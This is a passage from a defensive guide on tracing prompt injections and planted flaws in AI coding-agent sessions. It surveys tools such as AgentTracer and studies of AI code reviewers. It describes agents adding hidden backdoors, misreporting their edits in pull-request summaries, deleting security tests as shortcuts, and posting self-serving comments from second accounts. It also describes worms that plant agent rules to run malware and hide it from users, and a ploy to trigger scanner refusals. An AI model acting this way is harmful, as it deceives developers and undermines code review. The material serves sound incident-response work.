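| All sessions in the period | 1,000 |
| Claude Code wrote the commit | 600 |
| The session had this repository open | 30 |
| The session edited the suspect file | 4 |
| An edit contains the suspect lines | 1 |

The numbers in this example are invented, but the repository, file and edit checks would have narrowed the search to the same session even if the responder hadn't known which product was used. A fingerprint can also point to the wrong product. If the classifier missed Claude Code as often as it did in the first study, a responder who kept only sessions from the product it identified would discard the right Claude Code session 43% of the time.

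The product's name identifies a session by itself only when the product is rarely used, for example if only one developer used Devin that week, and only once. Otherwise, it mainly helps the responder decide which log folders to copy first and which company to ask to preserve its records.

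## Where did the harmful instruction enter the session?

A responder who has found the session behind harmful lines still doesn't know why the agent wrote them. In the invented project `shop`, the agent in session B was asked only to speed up the login check, but it also added three lines to `auth.py` that log in anyone who sends a certain hidden header. If a prompt injection caused that edit, the planted text should be in the material the agent received before it. The responder looks for the injection source (the page, file, issue or message that carried the text) and the injection point (the step in the log where the text entered the agent's context).

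### Working backward by hand

Session B's log might contain these entries:

| Time (UTC) | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 15:10:04 | Request | Speed up the login check |
| 15:10:09 | Call 1 | Read `auth.py` |
| 15:10:52 | Call 2 | Run the login tests, which pass slowly |
| 15:12:30 | Call 3 | Fetch issue 88, "Login is slow", with its comments |
| 15:13:47 | Call 4 | Search the project for `X-Probe-Key`, with no matches |
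| 15:15:20 | Call 5 | Read `cache.py` |
| 15:18:11 | Call 6 | Edit `auth.py`, adding six lines |
| 15:24:40 | Model message | A statement that the login check now uses the cache |

The investigation starts at call 6, which wrote the harmful lines. Three of its six lines cache the login result, which fits the request, and the other three accept the header. Call 5 makes sense for an agent that is adding a cache. Call 4 searched for `X-Probe-Key`, which has nothing to do with speed. Calls 1 to 3 all fit the request, so call 4 is the earliest action that the request doesn't explain, and the planted text probably arrived before it.

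The responder then reads everything the model had received by that point: the request, the results of calls 1 to 3, and any instructions that the software loaded at the start. The header's name first appears in the result of call 3, in a comment on issue 88. An unknown account posted the comment, claiming that the company's monitoring probes keep timing out and asking for requests with this header to skip the login check. That comment is the injection source, and the result of call 3 is the injection point.

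Legitimate and malicious steps often alternate, so stopping at the first innocent one is a mistake. A responder who stopped at call 5 would have missed the search for the header. The earliest unexplained action can also come long after the injection. An instruction to add something "the next time you edit the login code" may have no visible effect for an hour, and an instruction to leave out a safety check may produce no extra action at all. If the nearest material contains nothing suspicious, the responder has to read back to the start of the session.

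### The usual carriers

*CARI* (2026) lists earlier studies of attacks on coding agents through issues, pull requests, comments, configuration files, tool descriptions, tool results and skills, which are reusable packages of instructions. Each carrier leaves its evidence in a different place:

| Carrier | How the text reaches the agent | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Issue, pull request or comment | The agent fetches it for background | The raw tool result, because a browser hides HTML comments |
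| Web page | The agent opens it during research | The tool result, because the page may have changed since |
| Rule file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | The software loads it automatically | The file as it was during the session, even if Git doesn't track it |
| Dependency | The agent reads its documentation, or its code runs during a build | The exact package version and the machine's process records |
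| Outside tool | Its description or results enter the prompt | The tool's configuration and results |
| Error log or build output | The agent reads it while debugging | The tool result, and who triggered the error |
| Saved memory | The agent or its software reloads an earlier note | The memory files and the earlier session's log |

Rule files are easy to overlook because developers often copy them from strangers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took the rule files for the attacks in *Your AI, My Shell* from a public GitHub collection with more than 33,000 stars.

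An agent that refuses a harmful instruction from one source may follow one from another. In an NVIDIA test, Cursor blocked a command planted in a GitHub issue but installed a malicious Python package from a pull request, and the installation ran the hidden code. A refusal in the log therefore doesn't rule out a successful attack elsewhere in the session.

Attackers can plant text in an error log without access to the project. Applications often copy the input that caused an error into the error message, so an attacker can send a bad request that contains an instruction and wait for a debugging agent to read it. *LogJack* (Harsh Shah, 2026) tested eight models on cloud logs and build output that contained planted commands. When the agents had permission to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command word for word in 86% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

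Claude Sonnet 4.6 still ran some other dangerous command in 19% of those trials. It ran none on harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it even though no command matched. But Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials on harmless logs. So a dangerous command soon after an agent reads a log is a reason to inspect the log, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted anything there.

An injection stored in an agent's memory can take effect days later. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide such an attack into four stages: the text enters one session, persists in a memory or file, enters a later session, and changes what the agent does there. They tested five models as shopping, travel and finance agents, and on average about 42% of attacks completed all four stages. The stored note may be a summary of the original text, so searching earlier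 logs for the note's exact words can fail. The responder has to find the session where the note was saved and repeat the backward search there.

That earlier session may look harmless. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that a model may refuse a planted instruction and still leave it in memory, where it could be followed in a later session or by a weaker model.

### Finding planted text doesn't prove that it worked

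Malicious text in the log may have had no effect on the harmful edit. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) wrote rule files that described safety checks as bad engineering. They ran Claude Code and another agent, OpenCode, on 36 programming tasks with and without these files, testing OpenCode with two models.

The files changed the share of secure code by between −8 and +6 percentage points, depending on the agent and the wording. In 30 of 204 comparisons, only one version of the code was secure. It was the version written with the malicious file in 15 cases and the version written without it in the other 15, which is the even split that chance would produce. The team ran each task only once per condition, so a small effect could still exist.

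The agents' own comments didn't establish whether the file influenced their code either. In one task, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called the file adversarial and decided to ignore it, then wrote vulnerable code anyway. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. Those mentions help a responder find the file but don't show that it shaped the code.

A specific match is much stronger evidence than a general one. A missing bounds check is a common mistake, so a general rule against such checks might not have caused it. Session B's header has an unusual name that appears in the issue comment, then in the agent's search, then in the harmful edit, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

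### Three automated methods and where they fail

A session can contain hundreds of tool calls, so researchers have tried to automate the search. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups the existing methods into three strategies.

**Dependency graphs** connect two steps when data passes between them. If a web address from an issue later appears in a command, the graph links the issue to the command, and an investigator can follow that link backward. The graph misses the link when the agent rewrites the text or when a step takes no data from earlier ones. For example, a command that clears the agent's memory may have no parameters, so the graph can't link it to the page that prompted it.

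*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which tries to fix this by comparing the meaning of texts as well as their words. NeuroTaint also keeps the record of where a text came from when the text is stored in memory and retrieved in later sessions. On the paper's own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it reached an F1 of 0.93 for linking an untrusted source to a sensitive action.

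**Contribution scores** estimate how much each piece of input influenced an output. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calculates them from attention weights, the numbers inside a model that determine how strongly each part of a text affects the processing of the others. On one dataset, it had 95% precision and recall. It took about 10 seconds per case, compared with more than 100 for another method that repeatedly altered the input.

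Outsiders can't read the attention weights of a closed model, so Wang and colleagues suggest using an open one as a stand-in, but the scores then describe a model that didn't write the code. A score for a single output also doesn't show which other tool calls belonged to the attack. In *PromptLocate*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) say it is also hard to choose the score above which a passage counts as suspicious. Their program instead uses a trained detector to find the planted passage within a contaminated text, which would help once the responder knows which page to examine.

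**Removal tests** delete a piece of input, rerun the step and check whether the harmful action recurs. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a version with four conditions, which combine keeping or masking the user's request with keeping or cleaning the tool result. If the action recurs when the request is masked but not when the tool result is cleaned, the tool result is the more likely cause.

These tests can produce false positives. If the responder removed the text of `auth.py` from session B, the harmful edit would probably disappear too, because the agent would have nothing to edit. The tests can also miss a real source. If an issue and a rule file both carried the same instruction, the edit could recur after the responder removed either one.

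### How AgentTracer works

AgentTracer takes an agent's log and one suspicious event, such as a file deletion. It uses a dependency graph and also checks whether each step served the user's request.

In an example from Yao and colleagues, a user asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to a GitHub repository. The website contains a planted instruction. While doing the job, the agent adds the attacker's SSH key, which gives the attacker access to the account. It also reads the user's emails, verifies the GitHub account and clears its own memory. The memory clearing triggers the investigation, but auditors who looked only at that would leave the attacker's key in place.

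AgentTracer first builds a graph from the part of the log between the suspicious event and the nearest earlier user request. The points in the graph are the request and every page, email or file that a successful tool call introduced, and the lines between them are the tool calls. To decide where each line starts, AgentTracer uses a language model to read the agent's recorded reasoning and extract what the agent based each decision on. This lets AgentTracer connect the memory-clearing command to the website even though no data passed between them.

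**It then compares each tool call with the request.** A request usually names only the goal, so AgentTracer adds the ordinary steps needed to reach it. Yao and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to summarise `payroll.xlsx` if the total exceeds $1 million, and to send only the summary to an outside auditor. Finding and reading the file are permitted preparations. Each tool call then faces three checks:

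- **Action:** is this something the task calls for? Deleting the spreadsheet would fail.
- **Target:** is it aimed at the right file or person? Sending the summary to another address would fail.
- **Constraint:** does it respect the conditions? Sending the whole spreadsheet, or sending anything when the total is below $1 million, would fail.

AgentTracer marks a call as misaligned if it doesn't fit any part of the task. The user can delegate details, but only narrowly. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in `bill.txt`, that file may supply the payee and the amount, but it can't add new tasks.

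Finally, AgentTracer traces the misaligned calls backward from the suspicious event until it can find no earlier one. If that path begins at outside material, AgentTracer reports the material as the injection source and the log line where it entered as the injection point. Otherwise, it doesn't attribute the event to an injection, since the agent may have misunderstood the task or made an error.

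### How accurate AgentTracer is

Yao and colleagues collected logs of successful attacks from two benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, and marked the injection point and the malicious tool calls by hand. They mixed these logs with five months of ordinary Codex activity, which contained 1,800 requests, 9,000 tool calls and no injections. They then tested AgentTracer on 300 attacks from each benchmark.

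It identified the exact log line of the injection in 565 of 600 attacks (94.17%). Of the tool calls it included in the reconstructed attacks, 93.56% belonged there. It recovered about 90% of the malicious calls, so a responder who relied on its list could still miss some.

A smaller test on 100 attacks compared it with other methods. AgentArmor and *ARGUS* (2026) both check an agent's actions against their causes, and Codex simply received the log and the task of tracing the attack:

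| Method | Injection point found | Malicious calls recovered | Listed calls that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| ARGUS | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| Codex | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 48% | 91% |

NeuroTaint's low score contrasts with its 0.93 on its own benchmark. The two tests measure different things, and Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the rival programs from their published descriptions, so the comparison may understate how well those programs perform. Going by the Codex result, a team without a specialised tool can ask an ordinary agent to find the injection point, but it shouldn't trust that agent's list of the malicious steps.

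The team also removed parts of AgentTracer to see what each contributed. When they replaced the graph with one that connected calls in order of time, accuracy on the injection point fell from 91% to 74%. When they replaced the three checks with a language model's direct judgement, it fell to 64%. Searching the whole history instead of the part around the event barely changed accuracy, but took 31% more time and 51% more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). These increases are only relative, so readers can't use them to estimate the hours or money an investigation would take.

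Every event AgentTracer had to trace in these tests came from an attack. In a separate test on 100 clean logs, the three checks flagged 3.5% of legitimate steps, but the team didn't run the backward trace on them. It is therefore unclear how often AgentTracer would trace an agent's own mistake to a harmless web page.

AgentTracer also assumes that the log contains the agent's reasoning and that the attacker could not alter the log or the user's request. Some products record only a summary of the reasoning, and even complete reasoning may be unreliable.

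AgentTracer might not flag the call that planted the backdoor in session B. The attacks in these tests were separate malicious tool calls, but the harmful lines in session B were hidden inside an edit to `auth.py` that the user had asked for. That edit passes the checks on action and target. Only the constraint check could catch the backdoor, and only if it examined the content of the edit.

### When the trail leaves the session log

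NVIDIA demonstrated an attack on Codex in which the log contains the planted instruction but not its origin. A user asks Codex to change a small program's greeting from "Hello, World!" to "Hello OpenAI". The program uses a dependency that the attacker controls. When Codex builds the program, the dependency's code runs and writes an AGENTS.md file into the project. The instructions in that file are written to take precedence over the user's request and to make Codex describe the pull request as if it had followed that request.

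Codex added a line that delays the program by five minutes and a code comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the delay. The pull request summary omitted the delay. The greeting is still "Hello, World!" in the modified program that NVIDIA published, so Codex did the attacker's task but not the user's.

The AGENTS.md file explains the delay and the request doesn't, so the file is the injection source. But no tool call in the session created that file. The log would contain only the build command and its printed output, because the dependency's code ran as a separate program inside that command, and the agent's software doesn't record what such programs write to disk.

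The responder has to check other records. If the file's creation time falls during the build, the build is the most likely source. Process records from the machine may show which program wrote the file. The project's dependency list gives the exact version of each package, which the responder can download and inspect. The Git history shows who added each package.

Git wasn't tracking the AGENTS.md file, so it isn't in the commit, and it will be lost with the temporary machine unless someone copies it. The responder could then rebuild the project on an isolated machine and check whether the file appears. If it doesn't, the package may still be malicious, because malicious code can stay inactive outside its intended environment, as the dropper in the AISI case did.

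Yao and colleagues say AgentTracer doesn't directly trace this kind of attack. They suggest linking system records of files, processes and network traffic to the tool call that started the code.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI planned no changes because it concluded that the attack added little to the existing risk, since an attacker who controls a dependency can already run code. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment. The attack matters more to an investigator, because the harmful line appears in the log as the agent's own edit and nothing in the commit points to the dependency.

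### Code that runs before the first prompt

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes two ways for a repository to run an attacker's code as soon as a developer opens it in a coding agent and marks it as trusted. Neither has to wait for a build, a response from the model, or approval of a command.

The method for Codex uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A project's `.codex/config.toml` file can name a local program as an MCP server, and Codex starts that program when the project opens. Codex asks users to review hooks before they run, but this method doesn't need a hook.

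The attack on Claude Code changes PATH, the list of folders the computer searches for programs. Claude Code runs Git automatically at startup to learn about the repository. If the project's `.claude/settings.json` puts one of the project's own folders first in PATH, Claude Code instead runs the attacker's program, which is also named `git`. That program can carry out the attack and then call the real Git, so everything appears normal.

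Code that runs this early can write a rule file or change the source before the log contains any requests. The false Git program could also alter later commits. Datadog says the setting applies to programs the session starts, so the agent's `git commit` would probably run the attacker's version, which could add lines that no edit call wrote. A responder who finds lines with no logged origin should check for a false Git program before concluding that a person typed them.

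Datadog recommends watching for coding agents that start Git, Python, Node.js or a shell from inside the project folder, especially before the first prompt. An investigator can search existing process records for the same pattern. Legitimate tools also start this way, so the program's full path, parent process and start time matter. The investigator should read the repository's configuration files as they were when the session started, because a later commit may have removed the setting.

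### When no planted instruction turns up

If issue 88 contained nothing unusual and no other input mentioned the header, the responder should still check places that are easy to miss before ruling out an injection: subagents' logs, entries from before a compaction, saved memory and anything that ran before the first prompt. If these records are complete and contain no injected instruction, the operator may have asked for the backdoor, or the agent may have added it to get its task done.

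A message asking for the harmful change is the clearest evidence against an operator, but a careful person could split the request across sessions. One session might add a harmless-looking function that reads the header, and another might ask the agent to call it during login, so the responder should read the same person's other sessions in that repository. Later messages can also show that the person knew what the edit did, for example if they saw it and asked for a less obvious header name. A record that a person approved the edit is weaker evidence, since people often approve changes without reading them.

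All of this points only to an account, so the responder still needs login records to tell its owner from a thief.

An agent that adds harmful code without being told to is usually trying to get past an obstacle. Suppose the login tests in session B failed because the test program had no password, and the agent then added a header that let the test program in. If the tests use that header and pass right after the edit, the agent's attempt to finish its task explains the backdoor. That explanation is weaker if no test uses the header. The web server's logs may also show that someone outside the company has sent the header since the release. This would suggest that somebody already knew about it, although an attacker could also have found it in the published code.

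Agents sometimes stray from their instructions even when no attacker is involved. In the 100 clean logs that Yao and colleagues examined, 25 of 394 steps were real departures from the user's request. So the absence of a planted instruction is not by itself evidence against the operator.

### What replaying the session can establish

A responder can also test an explanation by rerunning part of the session. On an isolated machine, the responder restores the files and conversation to a point just before the suspicious decision, then lets the same model continue with and without the suspected text. Recorded or simulated tool results should replace live services so that the replay doesn't repeat the attack.

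The model may act differently each time a session is replayed. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Jaineet Shah (2026) explains that hosted models vary even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because small rounding differences depend on how the provider groups requests. Some current models don't let the user set a temperature. One replay therefore proves very little, and many replays give only an estimate of how often each outcome occurs.

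Suppose session B continues 20 times with the comment on issue 88 and 20 times without it:

| Condition | Runs with the harmful edit | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the comment | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| Without the comment | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |

These invented results would be good evidence that the comment makes the edit much more likely. They wouldn't prove that the comment caused the edit on 4 March, because the model also made the edit once without it.

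Where the replay starts also matters. If the responder restarts session B at call 2, the agent may never open issue 88, and the harmful edit disappears. Call 2 would then look like the cause, although it only ran the tests. To avoid this, Jaineet Shah looks for the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome. If restarting at call 4 often avoids the edit but restarting at call 5 almost never does, the agent settled on the edit at call 4. He tested the method on artificial examples with known answers and simulated tools, so its accuracy on real coding sessions is unknown.

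Restarting an agent can change its behaviour even when nothing else differs. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) therefore compares each altered replay with a placebo, which reruns the agent's original action through the same procedure. It also excludes failures that didn't recur reliably, which left only 62 of the 124 clean failures its agents produced in a simulated office. Everything in that office except the model was fully repeatable, whereas a real project depends on packages and websites that change.

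Replays also diverge quickly from the original session. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that after one option was removed in a test of web-browsing agents, the original and altered runs chose the same next action only 28% of the time. A responder can compare the decision just after the change, but later steps may effectively belong to a different session.

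Running more replays narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct for a consistent difference between the replays and the original session. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) makes this point about training software agents, and it applies equally here. If the provider has retired the model that ran session B, a thousand runs of its successor would give a precise estimate of the successor's behavior, which may differ from the retired model's.

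## How is suspect code examined for malicious patterns?

In the example of session B, the responder already knew which three lines were harmful. Often, though, an agent's commit changes hundreds of lines, and someone only suspects that a few of them are malicious. The responder then has to examine the whole diff, the list of added and removed lines. Starting with the program logic is slow, and a one-line install script can do more damage than anything in that logic.

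### The order of work

1. **Read the diff as plain text.** Opening a project in an editor or a coding agent can run code from it, so the responder works on an isolated machine without credentials. A copy of a developer's whole repository folder also brings its own Git settings, which can name programs for Git to run.
2. **Compare the diff with the task.** The session log contains the original request, and every changed block should serve it or be a plausible side effect. The commit message and pull request description can wait until after the code, because whoever planted the flaw may have written them.
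3. **List the files the task didn't need.** A change to a date format has no obvious reason to touch the login code. The list should include deleted files and files that a diff can't usefully display, such as images and compressed test data.
4. **Inspect everything that runs automatically.** This covers install scripts, build workflows, editor tasks and agent configuration.
5. **Read the program logic.** Code that handles logins, permissions, secrets or outside input comes first.

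If the change spans several commits, the responder should also read the combined result. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee et al., 2026) describes an attack on the image library OpenEXR in which an AI attacker altered two commits in a series of 87. One made a table grow only as needed and limited how far the program could read to match. The other restored the old limit. Each commit looked safe, but together they let the program read past the end of the table.

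### Files that run on their own

| File | When it takes effect | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Install script, for example in `package.json` | Someone installs the package | A new command, especially one that downloads something or starts an unfamiliar file |
| Build workflow in `.github/workflows/` | A push, pull request or release | Wider permissions, new access to secrets, a changed outside component |
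| Editor task in `.vscode/tasks.json` | Someone opens the folder, if the editor allows it | A task that starts without a click |
| Agent settings, such as `.claude/settings.json` | A session starts | New hooks, outside tools or changes to PATH |
| Agent rule file, such as `.cursorrules` | The agent loads its instructions | Commands to run, or requests to keep something from the user |

Reviewers often treat the agent files as personal preferences and skip them. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) describes how Mini Shai-Hulud, the worm family behind the SAP attack, took advantage of this. The worm searched the developer's home folder for the settings of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Copilot, Cursor and other agents. If an agent supported hooks, the worm added one that started the malware with every session. It left the existing hooks in place, so nothing appeared to break.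 For agents that use rule files, it added instructions for the model to run the malware and not mention it to the user.

Some of these files are in the home folder and won't appear in any commit, so the responder has to check the developer's machine as well as the repository.

The worm also created a Cursor rule that applied to every file in every conversation. Tenable advises treating any rule that broad as a serious finding. A team could use the same settings for its house style, though, so the rule's text matters more than its scope.

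Tenable recommends requiring a review for every change to these files, storing a hash of each file, and stopping the build if the hash no longer matches.

In the same campaign, the attacker surrounded the malicious code with a comment asking for help with weapons of mass destruction, so that an AI scanner's safety filter would refuse to process the file. A pipeline that treats a file as clean when the scanner gives no warning would then let the malware through. A responder should record a refused file as unexamined and pass it to a person or a conventional tool.

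### Patterns in the code

Most of the patterns that suggest malicious code also have ordinary uses:

| Pattern | Why it is suspicious | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Download at run time | The harmful code isn't in the commit, and its owner can change it later | Installers and updaters work this way |
| Check for a test environment | The code can behave well wherever anyone tests it, like the dropper in the AISI case | Tests often switch off emails and payments |
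| Weaker login, permission or input check | It may let an attacker in | The check has moved to another function |
| New dependency | It adds code that the diff doesn't contain | The feature needs it |
| Invisible characters or hidden comments | People see something different from what the computer or an agent reads | Some scripts and emoji need invisible characters |
| Encoded text | It hides commands from a search | Certificates and small images are stored this way |
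| Unexplained delay | It can outlast an automated test, or be the sabotage itself, as in NVIDIA's demonstration | Programs wait before retrying a failed connection |
| Deleted or loosened test | Nothing warns the team about the flaw | The intended behaviour has changed |

Datadog, a monitoring company, gives an example from an attack on tj-actions, a set of build components that many GitHub projects share. The payload was encoded in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, so a search for suspicious commands wouldn't have found the ones it contained.

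In its instructions for investigating a flagged pull request, Datadog warns that granting administrator rights or handling secrets can resemble an attack and cause false alarms. It tells the investigator to consider the author, linked tickets and comments before deciding. That context is useful only if it comes from someone other than the suspect. In the AISI case, the agent used a second account to post a favourable comment itself.

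### Reading a small diff

Suppose Dana asked an agent to show invoice dates as "05 March 2026" instead of "2026-03-05". This invented diff contains nothing that could do harm outside the example:

```
--- a/invoice.py
+++ b/invoice.py
 def invoice_page(user, order):
-    if order.owner != user:
-        raise PermissionError
-    date = order.date.isoformat()
+    date = order.date.strftime("%d %B %Y")
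     return render(order, date)

--- a/tests/test_invoice.py
+++ b/tests/test_invoice.py
-    assert "2026-03-05" in page
+    assert "05 March 2026" in page
-def test_stranger_cannot_open_invoice():
-    with raises(PermissionError):
-        invoice_page(stranger, order)

--- a/.vscode/tasks.json
+++ b/.vscode/tasks.json
+    "label": "Check dates",
+    "command": "python tools/check_dates.py",
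+    "runOptions": { "runOn": "folderOpen" }
```

The new date format and the edited assertion fit the request, but the task file doesn't. It makes the editor run a script, `tools/check_dates.py`, whenever someone opens the folder. The script isn't in the diff, so the responder has to find it, read it and look up who added it.

In `invoice.py`, the agent also removed two lines that stopped people from opening other customers' invoices. The check may have moved into `render` or into the code that calls `invoice_page`, so the responder searches for it there. If it no longer exists, the commit has created a serious vulnerability. The commit also deletes the test that would have caught this.

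Deleting both is suspicious, but it doesn't prove intent.

### Telling a planted flaw from an honest mistake

Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, tested AI reviewers on malicious pull requests made by reversing real security fixes. Each one reintroduced a vulnerability that developers had once written, presumably by accident. One pull request replaced a function that passes arguments to a program separately with one that builds a shell command from them, so a user's text could become part of the command. The pull request described this as routine "API normalization".

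The session log can supply what the code doesn't. For the invoice page, it might show any of these:

- **A mistake.** The agent rewrote the whole function for the new format and left out the check without mentioning it. This wouldn't explain the deleted test, which an accidental omission would normally leave in place and failing.
- **A shortcut.** The test failed because its imaginary customer had no account, and after two attempts to repair it the agent deleted both the test and the check.
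- **A planted instruction.** The agent had just read an issue that asked for invoices to open without a permission check.
- **Knowledge of the flaw.** The agent opened a stranger's invoice after the edit, saw that it worked, and kept the change.

The last of these is strong evidence that the agent had the information to recognise the flaw. Its absence doesn't show that the agent lacked that information, because an agent can know what an edit does without trying it. If the agent's final message describes the new date format in detail but omits the permission check, that omission is also important, though not necessarily deliberate.

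### What automated tools catch and miss

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis, which examines code without running it | Known dangerous patterns, such as user input that reaches a database command | Violations of the project's own rules, such as who may open an invoice |
| Dependency scanning, which compares packages with lists of known problems | Versions that someone has already reported | A new malicious package, and flaws in the project's own code |
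| Isolated execution, which runs code on a disposable machine and records what it does | Unexpected files, programs and network connections, however well the code hides them | Code that stays inactive during the test, and flaws that need a particular input |

Dependency scanning would have been little help to the first people who installed the malicious Cline release, because nobody had reported it yet. Isolated execution would probably miss session B's backdoor, which does nothing until a request contains the right header.

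Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, measured how much stricter methods can add to an ordinary AI review. They gave an AI attacker 159 vulnerable pull requests and up to five rounds in which to revise each one after the reviewer's comments. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, approved 33 of them while they were still exploitable. The team then repeated those 33 attacks against stricter reviews:

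| Review | Attacks caught, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Static analysis required before approval | 20 |
| Instruction to check that the root cause was gone | 23 |
| A working exploit supplied, with an instruction to run it | 29 |

The ordinary review had missed all 33, so the table shows how much each method adds on difficult cases rather than how often it works in general. Responders rarely start with an exploit, and even the reviewer that had one missed four attacks, sometimes because the exploit didn't cover the route that was still open.

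Passing tests can also mislead an AI reviewer. In an attack described by Yang and colleagues, Sonnet 5 ran 22 tests and about 800,000 automatically generated inputs on a version of the compression library xz with a planted flaw. Everything passed, so it approved the change without ever opening the altered commits individually. Two other AI reviewers caught the flaw.

### How often do people notice planted flaws?

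There is little recent evidence on this. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 developers using AI coding assistants. Only two caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One noticed that a profile page trusted the user ID in the request, which let anyone edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any concerns remained. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. Nobody had planted these flaws, and 14 people are too few for a reliable rate.

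*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) used deliberate backdoors. Participants compared files for 15 minutes without a warning, then for five more minutes after the researchers told them that a backdoor might be present. The researchers treat their results as qualitative evidence, not as a detection rate. They gave participants the right files, so the study did not test whether participants could find those files themselves.

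Ordinary review also missed the backdoor in the best-known real case. In 2024, an attacker who had contributed to xz for years added a backdoor that reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions. An engineer discovered it by chance while investigating slow logins.

### How often do AI reviewers catch them?

An older study, *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025), found that Copilot's review feature often missed serious flaws, such as database injection, and commented mainly on style and spelling. The samples contained known vulnerabilities rather than deliberate sabotage, and the models and products have changed since.

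Yang and colleagues provide the largest recent test. Six AI models planted 1,088 working flaws in 14 widely used C and C++ libraries, and three AI reviewers tried to find and repair them. The researchers then ran each attacker's exploit on the reviewed code. Claude Code caught 85% of the flaws with Sonnet 5 and 88% with Opus 4.8, while Codex with GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. The share of exploits that still worked after review depended heavily on how the attacker had hidden the flaw:

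| How the attacker hid the flaw | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one commit, written from a task description | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| In one commit, written with the real fix as a model | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
| In a series of 50 to 199 real commits | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% |

Reviewers that rejected a change but repaired the wrong code were counted as missing the flaw, and these cases make up 79% of GPT-6-Sol's misses. The rejection would have been enough for someone who only wanted a warning, but about nine in ten of these reports never named the planted code. The test covered only memory errors, and the prompt asked reviewers to look for them, so the rates may not apply to a login backdoor.

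**Of the flaws that Sonnet 5 missed in the long series of commits, 38% were missed because it never saw the planted lines.** In another comparison, of 143 attacks, Sonnet 5 caught 80% when given the whole series and 90% when given only the altered commits and those that depended on them. A session log can narrow a review in the same way by listing what the agent changed.

Reviewers also did better when they wrote their own test inputs. Sonnet 5 wrote none in 60% of its misses, compared with 27% of its catches. Part of this difference may arise because a reviewer that already suspects some code is more likely to test it.

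Missing tests and altered comments deserve particular attention. When an attacker imitated a real fix but dropped its test, the flaw survived Sonnet 5's review 34% of the time, compared with 5% when the attacker kept every line of the test. In the long series, flaws survived 39% of the time if the attacker had rewritten a nearby comment and 18% if not, although this difference weakened once the researchers accounted for the project and the attacker.

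A second reviewer model from another company would help catch flaws that the first one misses. GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the flaws that Sonnet 5 missed, and only 28 of the 1,088 flaws were missed by all three reviewers.

### The effect of a reassuring description

Melo and colleagues tested how much an AI reviewer's decision depends on what the author says about the code. They wrote up to 15 descriptions for each harmful change and, in the final test, gave the resulting 1,062 pull requests to eight AI reviewers. The prompt asked for a code review but did not mention security.

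Descriptions were most effective at misleading reviewers when they made claims the reviewers couldn't check. The five weaker reviewers rejected fewer than 35% of the pull requests when the description claimed that the team had already approved the change or that another program required it. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more under every description. Reviewers more easily caught false claims that the diff contradicted, such as references to nonexistent new tests.

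The wording of a pull request's description could reverse a reviewer's decision about the same code. GLM-5 approved some harmful changes because their descriptions claimed an earlier approval, but it rejected more than 80% of those changes under other descriptions. The rejection rates probably understate how often these reviewers would reject harmful pull requests in a random sample, because the team kept only those that at least one of two smaller models had failed to catch.

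Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, tested Claude Code and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, on 33 vulnerabilities that they put back into real projects:

| | Claude Code | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected with a bare description | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Approved after the attacker refined the text | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |

The attacker could try up to ten refinements on a private copy of the review system, so these are not the odds for a single attempt. Approvals were also inconsistent. When the team repeated the reviews that had ended in approval, Claude Code approved again about three quarters of the time and CodeRabbit about two thirds of the time.

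Removing the description, commit message and code comments restored detection in every case except the four that had passed with a bare description. A responder can apply this precaution with little effort by having one reviewer examine the code alone, then comparing the reviewer's findings with the author's account.

Vulnerable code is more likely to pass review when the attacker can change the explanation as well as the code. In the study by Gong and colleagues, Sonnet 5 approved 21% of the vulnerable pull requests when the attacker could revise only the code, and 44% when the attacker could also edit the description and reply to the reviewer.

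### False alarms

A high detection rate means little if the reviewer also flags most safe code. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested six models on files with known vulnerabilities and on repaired versions of such files. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 96% of the vulnerable files, but also 88% of the repaired ones. Five of the six models flagged at least 88% of the repaired files. Some of those warnings identified other real bugs, but of the 240 the researchers checked, 75% were wrong. Even on the vulnerable files, most models usually gave the wrong reason.

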